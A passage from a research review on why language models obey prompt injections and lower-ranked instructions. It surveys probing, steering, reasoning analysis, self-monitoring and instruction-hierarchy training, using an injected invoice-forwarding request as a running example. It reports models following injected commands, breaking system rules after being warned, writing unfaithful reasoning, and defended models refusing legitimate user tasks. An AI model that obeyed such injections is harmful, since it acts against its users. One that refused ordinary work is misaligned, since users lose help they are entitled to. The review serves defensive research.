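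In these main tests the attacker was the user, but the supplier is a third party. Wen and colleagues also built 600 prompts in which the attack was inside a block of retrieved text, and Qwen3-4B complied with 25% of them. Patching in the average activation from resistant runs reversed at most 43.3% of these cases. Random noise at the same layer reversed the same share, so this test showed no sign of an effect specific to the resistant runs' activations.

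They suspected that the average failed because the prompts covered 300 topics, and differences between topics obscured the difference between obeying and resisting. In a follow-up pilot with 60 prompts, they used states from direct attacks instead. This reversed 95.5% of 44 successful attacks at layer 24, and the refusals were coherent. The pilot's own average reversed 15.9% at the same layer. The comparison suggests that a suitable state can also stop indirect attacks, but they report no random control for the pilot, and that control had undermined the larger test.

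Both tests also put the retrieved text inside the user's message. A model that attributed the text to the user would have read the role tag correctly, so these prompts can't show whether a model ignores a tool tag.

Wen and colleagues came closer to the invoice case by simulating agents that received the attack in a tool result. A probe perfectly separated tool results with an injection from those without one. Predicting whether Mistral-7B would obey was much harder. Against a chance rate of 50%, the probe ranked an obedient run above a resistant one 72% of the time on one benchmark and 54% on AgentDojo. Patching did no better than random noise at any layer.

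They think the decision in these cases spreads over several steps of writing and acting, so changing one token's state can't control it. Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. With reasoning switched on, the best flip rate for Qwen3-4B was only 21%. The sharp late decision point is therefore well supported for single replies without reasoning, but today's assistants mostly work in several steps.

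### Reading which side will win

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English, to study conflicts between a system message and a user. They tested eight models with 114,800 prompts each. When given only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

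To measure what the system role contributes, they also put both instructions in a single user message. They then calculated

system authority = (share following the system message) − (share following the same instruction when it comes first in a user message).

A positive value means that moving an instruction into the system message makes it more likely to win.

| Model | System authority |
|---|---|
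| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the value rises with size, from −0.03 to +0.19 to +0.45. We would expect the opposite if larger models simply obeyed everyone more readily. But this is only three models, and Google may have trained the largest one harder on the hierarchy. Llama 3.3 70B shows that size alone doesn't produce respect for the system message. Laddha and colleagues note that the comparison also splits one message into two, so it changes more than the role.

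Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B because it followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. After they balanced the two outcomes, a probe on the last token before the reply predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy. That is 17 points more than the 80% reached by a classifier given only which conflict it was, how each side had phrased its instruction and which side had which instruction.

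They point out that a readable signal is expected, since a model that produces both outcomes must represent the difference somewhere. The signal also varies with the kind of conflict. Probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another averaged 50% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B, no better than guessing, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. If these networks had a single general representation of "the system wins", the probes should have transferred better between categories.

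Steering gave more direct evidence. They trained one probe on each of four of the conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised the share of replies that followed the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. They counted only coherent replies, which was necessary because one setting seemed to double compliance while 98.3% of the replies were repeating loops. Compliance rose above 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and side, and didn't change in the other two.

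The direction that best separated the two outcomes was nearly useless for steering, at 15.6%. Any probe, including one that measures roles, can similarly find a direction that predicts what a model will do even though the model doesn't use it.

### Whether steering restores respect for rank

An earlier experiment on the same Llama model gives reason to doubt that raising a model's compliance with the system message reveals some suppressed respect for the system's authority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions, some ranked by role and some by social cues such as a majority against a minority. Probes could predict which instruction would win from fairly early layers in both cases, but they found distinct directions for the two kinds of conflict.

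Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. When the system and the user conflicted, the system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. The majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of the prompts where those two conflicted. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of the system-user prompts and 16.4% of the majority-minority prompts. Zeng takes this as a sign that the model detects system-user conflicts better but still fails to resolve them in the system's favour.

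Zeng then tried to transfer the model's deference to majorities to system-user conflicts. The steering direction was the model's average internal state under social conflicts minus its average state under system-user conflicts. In the test, one side asked for a very short answer and the other for a long one. Steering shortened the answer whichever side had asked for brevity, so it favored the system's instruction in one arrangement and the user's in the other. Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction following regardless of role. But it may only have made answers shorter, and in one arrangement a random direction eventually did so too.

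A later method works much better, but only because the researchers specify whom it should favour. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) find the parts of the network where the lower-ranked instruction has more influence than the higher-ranked one. They then strengthen the stored values for one instruction and weaken those for the other. On Llama 3.1 70B, this raised obedience to the system message from 4.9% to 92.0% in one test. Adding a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow the rule raised it only to 31.7%.

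The same edit works in reverse. When Zeng and colleagues used it to favour an intern's instructions over a chief executive's, Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to the chief executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The researchers choose which passage the method gives more weight. It therefore shows that these models can follow the system's instruction when it has enough weight, but gives no evidence that they already represent which instruction should take priority.

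### Whether the two bodies of results conflict

The probes in these experiments answer different questions. The table compares what they can tell us.

| Work | What the probe predicts | Evidence about who wrote the text | Evidence about who should be obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Which role tag the text resembles internally | Some, if the score reflects attribution | None |
| Edelman and colleagues | Whether the text registers as tool output | Good, for text that impersonates another role | None |
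| Wen and colleagues | Whether an attack is present | None | None |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues; Zeng | Which side's instruction the reply will follow | None | None |

The results of Wen and colleagues and of Balp-Straffon and colleagues are compatible with role confusion. Suppose the supplier's email contains a request to forward invoices, and the assistant mistakes it for the user's request. The email still differs from one without the request, so a probe could detect the injection from the first layer. A probe at the last token could also predict that the assistant will obey. Every measurement would come out as reported, although the assistant never recognised that the request came from someone other than the user.

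They also don't support it, because in both groups' main experiments the user really did write the disputed instruction, so there was no false identity to fool the model. When Llama 3.1 8B follows the user's instruction over the system's, it may have identified both parties correctly but not learned that the system ranks higher. That would be a mistake about authority, which belongs to the principal explanation. It may instead have learned the ranking but given it little weight, which would fit the values explanation. A probe that predicts which instruction the model will follow can't distinguish these two cases.

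Evidence of a real conflict would be injections in tool output that the model internally represents as a stranger's words and obeys anyway. The nearest test is Ye and colleagues' low-scoring trials, where obedience was rare. The measurement needs repeating with requests that clearly come from someone other than the user but that the model would readily carry out for its user, since a command to upload a secret file may fail for reasons unrelated to its source.

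Researchers could then use patching to run the information test inside the model. For an injection that the model obeys, they would replace only the part of its hidden states that represents the source, so that the request registered as tool output. If the model stopped obeying, misattribution would be a cause. If it still obeyed, the fault would lie in how it treats sources or in whether it uses that information at all. Edelman and colleagues' probes suggest where to find that part, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues' work shows that the most accurate direction may be the wrong one to change.

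For now, the internal evidence for role confusion is strongest for a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the link between probe scores and attack success comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. In a later essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that this model also separates its roles unusually cleanly. They add that the leading closed models now mostly resist text that imitates their reasoning, apparently because they have learned to reject reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, those models still identify the source of text by its style and have only become stricter about one style. Outside researchers can't check this with probes because they can't access closed models' hidden states.

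## What models' written reasoning shows

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without access to hidden states. If an assistant forwards the invoices, its reasoning may show that it attributed the request to the user, treated the supplier as entitled to make it, or identified the problem and went ahead anyway. Kariyappa and Suh used such reasoning to sort failures by the step at which each began.

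### Three stages and the three explanations

Kariyappa and Suh assign each failed reply to the earliest of their three stages that went wrong. In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that the model should have followed. In a conflict resolution failure, the reasoning covers the relevant instructions but chooses the wrong ones to obey. In a response realization failure, the reasoning chooses the right instructions but the reply breaks them.

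These stages don't correspond one to one with the separation, principal and values explanations. Conflict resolution covers mistakes about a source or its rank. It also covers treating text meant only for reading as a command, because the model has then added an instruction that doesn't belong. The table applies the definitions to reasoning an assistant might write before forwarding the invoices.

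| What the reasoning says | Stage that failed | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Something about the email, but nothing about a summary | Identification | None; the assistant lost track of its task |
| The email contains a request, so the next step is to carry it out | Conflict resolution | Separation |
| The user wants the invoices forwarded | Conflict resolution | Principal (wrong source) |
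| The supplier is entitled to ask for the invoices | Conflict resolution | Principal (wrong authority) |
| The supplier has no authority, but helping is easy | Conflict resolution | Values |
| The task is only a summary, so the invoices should stay put | Response realization | Values, or a slip in carrying out the decision |

A count of conflict resolution failures therefore can't favour any one of the three explanations.

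### Where the reasoning went wrong

Kariyappa and Suh started from IHEval, a benchmark in which a user's message conflicts with the system message and a program checks which one the reply followed. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between the two messages and left the conflict unchanged. Each conversation length had 541 tests of rules about format and wording, such as a required number of bullet points, and 1,860 safety tests, in which the user tried to extract protected text or override a rule. They ran each test once on Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

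A judge model then read the reasoning behind each failed reply. It was given the conflicting instructions and their correct ranking, so it only had to check whether the reasoning mentioned both instructions, identified the conflict and ranked them correctly.

Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, especially on the format and wording tests. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly failed those tests at conflict resolution, but at longer distances it increasingly failed at identification. Gemma shifted the same way, though it failed much less often. On the safety tests, Gemma rarely failed at any distance, while Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution. Claude's safety failures rose modestly with distance and were mostly realization failures.

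Qwen's shift is hard to explain by values. The system message had the same authority at every distance, but the reasoning became less likely to take proper account of it, which looks more like losing track of a rule than choosing to break it. This is less certain because the judge's scoring rule counted an identification failure when the reasoning mentioned both instructions but missed the conflict between them. The definitions put that mistake under conflict resolution.

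### A right decision and a wrong reply

In one safety test, the system message contained a made-up access code and an instruction not to include the code in a reply. The user asked for a description of the system message in another format. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then converted the whole message, including the code.

This could be a failure of values, since the model knew the rule and broke it at the user's request. It could also be a slip, because converting a text involves copying its contents, including the code. Some of Claude's failures were more clearly slips. After Kariyappa and Suh had Claude check its own replies, many of the remaining failures were refusals that quoted the protected phrase, and in refusing, Claude was not putting the user's wishes above the rule.

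Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, applied the same stages to a task in which slips are easy to recognise. The system message told the model to transform the user's message, for instance by swapping capital and small letters, while the user's message told it to transform the system message. Only the exact output required by the system message counted as success. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 9.7% of tests, but in 97.5% of the failures that the researchers sorted, it had chosen to follow the system message and then made a mistake in the transformation.

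Realization failures were the largest category in eight of the nine models, at 69.1% to 98.2%. The exception, Gemma4-12B-it, failed mostly at identification (53.9%). These shares cover only answers that matched neither instruction, so they leave out replies that obeyed the user. They still show that a realization failure can be a lack of competence, at least when the task is exacting.

### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

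In Kariyappa and Suh's experiment with English and French, the system message for Gemma-4-31B-IT included an English-only rule among about ten lines of ordinary guidance. The model stopped following the rule as the conversation grew longer. When asked, though, it could still spot the conflict, and it was almost always right about whether its own reply had broken the rule.

The model could still find the rule but didn't apply it. Someone who favours the values explanation could call this knowing disobedience, but the model may have overlooked the conflict, much as a writer misses a spelling mistake while drafting and catches it when proofreading. When the model found the rule, the question had alerted it to a possible conflict, and it didn't have to answer the user at the same time.

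A similar gap appears with real injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages with planted instructions, most of them from live websites. Each model served both as a detector and as an agent doing a task for a user. In 74.15% of the 11,035 cases where an agent followed the injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when tested as a detector. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

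These figures overstate how often an attacker would have succeeded. A reply counted as following the injection if it moved at all in the requested direction, even by adopting a certain tone. In another test on a sample of the tasks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the original injections achieved their full goal against Sonnet 5 only 2.05% of the time.

A flag is also weak evidence that the agent knew it was under attack. Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of clean pages, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged about 98% of attacked ones. It would therefore have flagged almost any injection it followed, whether or not it noticed the attack while working.

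*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes tests in which models ranked listings, such as rental homes, after researchers added text about an invented concept. Most models almost never mentioned manipulation in their reasoning, though they could recognise the concept as fake when asked. Only Claude Opus 4.8 flagged manipulation at a consistent rate, in 10% to 32% of cases when the text followed the listings in the user's message, but in only 6% to 10% when the text came from a search tool. The rate should have been higher for the search tool if the model had treated the tool tag as a reason for caution.

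Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, call this kind of mismatch a "knowledge–action gap". Their probes could detect from a model's hidden states whether a tool had just returned an injection, yet Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B often failed to discuss the risk in their reasoning or to respond to it adequately. Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning about injection at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected one. In difficult AgentDojo settings, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

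This comes close to the information test. The models mostly stopped obeying the injection without any retraining, which counts against a settled willingness to obey strangers. But the inserted passage also steered them away from the injection, so it did more than inform them.

### Having the model check itself

Kariyappa and Suh tried to close the gap with two kinds of self-monitoring. An input monitor runs the same model in parallel on the conversation to check only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If so, the software adds a warning and restarts the reply. An output monitor has the model review its draft and rewrite it if the draft breaks a rule.

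Even a fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, which didn't mention any particular conflict, sharply reduced failures on format and wording tests. The output monitor worked best on these tests, cutting failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. Self-monitoring also slowed Gemma's responses to harmless requests, raising the median time by 17% with the input monitor and 48% with the output monitor. Claude's input monitor gave unnecessary warnings on 12.2% of harmless format and wording tests, compared with 0.2% for Gemma's.

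The monitors helped less when the attacker could adapt. Compared with no monitoring, the best monitor for GPT-5.3 reduced failures by 86% on the fixed tests, but it reduced successful attacks by only 45% when another model could revise each attack up to eight times. The adaptive tests came from a different benchmark, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

The input monitor detected almost all of the adaptive attacks that still succeeded. The model had been warned in those cases and still broke the higher-ranked instruction, so it didn't simply fail to notice the conflict. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the values explanation. But where the researchers could read the reasoning, the remaining failures had often shifted towards realization, and some may have been slips like the refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

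Only one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, AgentDojo, used instructions planted in tool outputs. Both monitors cut the attack success rate against Gemma from 3.69% to zero. The rates for GPT-5.3 and Claude were 0.53% and zero before monitoring, which left little room for improvement. Kariyappa and Suh did not sort the AgentDojo failures by stage.

### How far to trust the reasoning

All of the sorted failures involved a conflict between a system message and a user message, which both come from principals. The results therefore show how models rank two parties that each have some authority. A model could get that ranking wrong and still give a stranger's email no authority.

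Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model reached its decision. Researchers call reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models that reason at length before answering generally produce more faithful reasoning than other models, but it is not entirely faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hint without mentioning it, or kept reasoning after settling on an answer.

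According to the same review, reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. That may be little reassurance here, because a model hardly needs long reasoning to decide whether to forward some invoices. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that leading models' reasoning was usually easy to follow and complete enough for a reader to reach the same answer, but they tested the models on challenging problems. Kariyappa and Suh themselves warn against treating reasoning as "an infallible record of latent computation".

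Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested whether agents decide to obey an injection while they reason or before they start. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first read the planted text, then ran the rest several times. If *p*(*s*) is the chance of obeying from situation *s*, and *ȳ* is the overall rate of obedience, the share of the variation in outcomes already fixed at that point is

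*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)).

*V* is 1 if the agent either always obeys or never obeys in each situation, and 0 if it is equally likely to obey in every situation. If the agent obeyed 90% of the time in half of the situations and 10% of the time in the other half, *V* would be 0.64. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with reasoning on.

Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and had the model continue from there. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that was still open, and the first 70% settled 62%. So the reasoning is part of how this model decides, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that changing one late hidden state has much less effect when reasoning is on. But much of the outcome was fixed before the reasoning began, and for that part the reasoning may only justify a decision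 already made. Reasoning made Qwen3 less likely to obey injections, but it made Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to obey them.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence of what it noticed than of what it missed. A model that writes that the access code must not appear has clearly registered the rule, even if the rest of its reasoning is unfaithful. A model that never mentions the system's instruction may have overlooked it or may have taken it into account without writing it down. Similarly, if an assistant wrote that a stranger had asked for the invoices, that would be good evidence that it knew this, but we could conclude very little if it didn't mention who asked.

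## Experiments in training models to rank instructions by source

Researchers can test an explanation of why models obey injected instructions by training a model with the remedy that the explanation implies. If the training corrects the real fault and not only a symptom, the model should become better at resisting new attacks as well as those used in training.

### What each explanation would have developers train

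If the fault is in the model's values, developers should reward it for leaving strangers' requests alone and stop rewarding compliance for its own sake. A training example based on the invoice case would clearly show that the supplier wrote the request, and the model would score well only if it wrote the summary and sent nothing. Su and colleagues' training of Qwen3-8B to ignore stray remarks came close to this. A model trained this way should ignore any stranger it recognises, whatever the request, but it might still fail to recognise one who is well disguised.

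If the separation explanation is right, training should include examples in which the same words are a command in one place and data in another. "Forward the invoices" would be a command when the user types it and a sentence to translate when it appears in a letter. Because the wording is identical, the model has to learn to distinguish the two by where the words appear. It should then cope with new wordings and tasks.

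If models obey injected instructions because they don't know who their principal is, developers should train them to identify the source of text when its style and label disagree. For example, a passage might sound like the user but appear under a tool tag, and the right answer would be that it came from the tool. Because users can delegate authority, developers should also reward the model for asking when it is unsure. This training should help against disguises the model hasn't seen before.

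Real training sets mix these recommendations. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models to follow a hierarchy of five ranks, says the common diagnosis is that models lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing a priority between sources. This diagnosis covers the separation explanation and half of the principal explanation, so a good result rarely supports one explanation alone.

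### Training on conflicts between ranks

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. In some training examples, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had the highest rank. In others, the instructions conflicted, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web browsing, they also trained another model to write injections that confused the target model, and planted these in search results.

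The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and jailbreaks. Training on the hierarchy examples improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on the omitted attacks, compared with a model that had the same training without those examples. Stating the hierarchy in the system message, without any training on it, was much less effective.

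Wallace and colleagues trained models to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool outputs, which they acknowledged was a simplification. This was close to the remedy implied by the values explanation. A coding assistant that had fully learned this rule would ignore the instructions in a project's README even when the user wanted it to follow them.

OpenAI's newer training set has a more exact rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from the set *B*<sub>0</sub> of all possible responses and work down the ranks. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

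*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if the two sets overlap, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> if they don't.

The model thus follows a lower-ranked instruction whenever some response can satisfy both it and every higher-ranked instruction. Read literally, this rule gives the wrong result in the invoice case, because an assistant can both summarise the email and forward the invoices, and would therefore follow the supplier's request. Kariyappa and Suh's broader definition of a conflict avoids this error, as does the Model Spec's rule on tool outputs.

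The tasks in IH-Challenge are deliberately easy, so that failures come from the conflict between instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. A higher-ranked message might tell the model to include a certain word, to write only valid JSON or to keep a PIN secret. An attacking model then writes the lower-ranked message and revises it after testing it on the model in training. A short program marks each answer. One group of tasks guards against models that refuse everything by including requests that look forbidden but are allowed, and counting refusal as a failure. For example, the system message might include a password and a note that it isn't confidential.

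Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks by reinforcement learning. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI set of injections against agents, and from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The model also got better at resisting a held-out type of attack that imitates a system message. When paid attackers could keep revising their attempts, they succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one.

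Training on tasks with PINs and JSON evidently helped the model resist instructions to send malicious emails, a very different task. It is less clear what the model learned. In the training tasks with a real conflict, the attacker always writes the lower-ranked message, so "follow the higher rank" and "ignore whatever reads like an attack" mostly earn the same reward. The tasks where a harmless request looks forbidden do distinguish the two rules, and the results of training without them provide some evidence about values.

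| Training tasks | Robustness | Allowed requests carried out | Helpfulness on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the tasks that penalise needless refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Without those tasks, the model became more reluctant in general, but its robustness rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the ten-point gain over the original GPT-5-Mini therefore didn't depend on making the model less willing to help. If excessive willingness were the main fault, reducing it would probably have had a larger effect.

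### Training a preference for the user's answer

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues developed Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They took the training examples from an ordinary set of instructions with accompanying data, and put the data in a separate message with the role "input". In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The input names an omelette and then asks about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a history of yoga.

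The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. For a prompt *x*, the loss to be minimised is

*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − *β* log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)] ).

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Chen and colleagues set *β* to 0.1, so if training makes the recipe ten times as probable as before and the history of yoga a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

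They built 19,157 such examples, none of which involved an agent using tools. Even so, the trained models resisted injections much better on AgentDojo.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | User tasks completed before | User tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 0.7% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% | 1.2% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 1.9% | 59.8% | 84.5% |
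| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

The jump in the number of tasks Llama 3.3 70B completed is specific to that model. Before the training, it often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in loops. The training happened to fix both problems, though Chen and colleagues don't know why.

Another of their tests measured more directly whether the model had learned to tell commands from data. They put 804 commands in the input, and the user asked the model to rewrite each one more clearly. The original Llama 3.3 70B paraphrased 19.8% of them correctly, and the trained version 78.9%. The trained model had to read each command closely and rework its wording, so it had learned more than to skip anything that sounds like a command. This is the result we would hope for under the separation explanation.

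The training teaches models to treat everything in the input role as data, never as commands, so it works only if the application already knows which text to distrust. It would not protect someone who pastes in an article with an instruction in its last line, because the whole article would arrive in the user's message. The trained models also remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them. When an attacker could use the network's internal calculations to search for text that made the injection work, attacks on the 70B model still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

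### The same words as a command and as data

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues came closest to a direct trial of what the separation explanation recommends. Their training examples use the kind of conflict they had tested models on, in which the system message and the user's message each ask the model to transform the other. If *T*<sub>i</sub> is the transformation that system message *s*<sub>i</sub> asks for and *T*<sub>j</sub> the one that user message *u*<sub>j</sub> asks for, the preferred and rejected answers are

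*y*<sup>+</sup> = *T*<sub>i</sub>(*u*<sub>j</sub>) and *y*<sup>−</sup> = *T*<sub>j</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>).

Each pair of instructions appears in both orders, so an instruction to swap capital and small letters is the command in one example and the text to be transformed in another. A program computes both answers, so there is no doubt about which is right.

They trained two models on 9,544 of these examples with DPO and tested them on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. They measured conflict resistance, which is the model's score when a lower-ranked instruction interferes divided by its score on the same task without interference. Average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it, with gains in all ten test categories. These included injections in tool results and non-English conversations, although the training examples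 had only system and user messages and were all in English. Average performance on tasks without conflicts barely changed.

The training examples contained no emails, web pages or attempts to steal anything, so the models can't have learned to recognise familiar attacks. They seem to have learned something general about which text to act on. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues describe this as treating the higher-ranked message as a function and the lower-ranked one as the data it operates on.

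The results are not evidence for the separation explanation alone, because each example also penalises the model for doing what the lower-ranked message asks, which is how one would train it to correct a failure of values. Message order also complicates the results. The system message comes before the user's message, and a user's request usually comes before the tool output it leads to, so a model that had learned to obey the earliest instruction would also have done well on much of the test.

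The researchers also tested whether these examples add anything to more common ones. They trained the same models on 6,306 examples from NVIDIA's HieraSuite, in which at least one side of the conflict is a restriction, such as a limit on length. Adding the new examples raised conflict resistance by a further 18.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 for Gemma4-12B-it. However, the combined set was two and a half times as large as the HieraSuite set alone, so some of that gain may have come from training on more examples.

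### Legitimate instructions that the models ignored

A model can reach a low attack success rate by ignoring too many instructions, so its mistakes with harmless ones help show what it has learned. Wallace and colleagues found that their model followed compatible instructions nearly as well as before on most tests, but did worse on harmless questions about its system message and on permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues' model did only slightly worse on tests of needless refusal, but its answers became less appealing, beating those of OpenAI's older model o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

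The worst case came from SecAlign, the method that Meta-SecAlign replaced. SecAlign always placed the practice injection at the end of the data. Models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's. In one example, the user asked the assistant to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, and the assistant returned an empty reply. Llama 3.3 70B completed only 15.5% of its users' tasks after training with the injections always at the end. Moving about half of them to the start of the data raised this to 84.5%. Attack success also rose, from zero to 1.9%, so comparing the models on attack success alone would favor the one that ignored its users.

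Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found the same behavior in prompts that contained no attacks. They tested SecAlign and an older method, StruQ, on two models. Each prompt held two exam questions, and they counted how often the model refused each one. The table gives their results for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
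|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Both questions were harmless and came from the same exam, so their order is the only plausible reason for the difference. With five questions in a prompt, a StruQ-trained Mistral model refused a question more often the later it came.

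Li and colleagues also report that words common in attacks trigger refusals in harmless text. Their evidence is much stronger for external filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's input, than for the trained models. Such words raised one filter's false alarm rate by 49.4 points. The largest rise among the trained models was 12.4 points, and one model refused nothing. Li and colleagues also claim that the training makes models worse on unfamiliar topics, based on lower exam scores after training. They had no matching set of familiar topics for comparison, so the training may have made the models worse in general.

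They didn't test Meta-SecAlign, which directly addresses the fault they found by varying positions. But this removes only one shortcut, and a model may learn others.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether such training teaches a model to use roles at all. They began with a GPT-3.5 model trained on data built using Wallace and colleagues' method. The system message limited when the model could give, say, legal advice, and the user asked for something outside those limits. They then added a sentence telling the model to disregard the limits. The model should ignore this sentence if it is in the user's message but follow it if it is in the system message, because there it comes from the party who set the limits.

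The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. At least in this test, training had made the source of the sentence almost irrelevant to the model's response, and the model now ignored a legitimate instruction that the original sometimes followed. An ordinary injection test would have missed this because it puts the suspicious sentence only in the lower-ranked message.

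Wang and colleagues wrote about 2,300 harmless examples to train Llama 3 8B. The system message gave a task, such as classifying a question as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message was a question that the model could either classify or answer, and the right response was to classify it. They then tested the model on real attacks, which it could not have memorised because the training data contained none.

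| Attack | Original model | Trained on the first examples | Trained with swapped examples too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a secret through a summary | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Getting a secret by overriding the rules | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Extracting the system message | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Forcing a grant of access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The figures are the share of attacks that the model resisted. The first round of training helped a lot, but in some of the remaining failures the model broke off its assigned task to check a sentence's grammar. It did so because the user's message asked it to and grammar checking was like the tasks that system messages had contained in training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task regardless of who set them.

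Wang and colleagues then added examples with the contents swapped, a fix that again follows from the separation explanation. This cut the success rate of extraction attacks, which weren't in the training data, from two in three to almost zero (last column).

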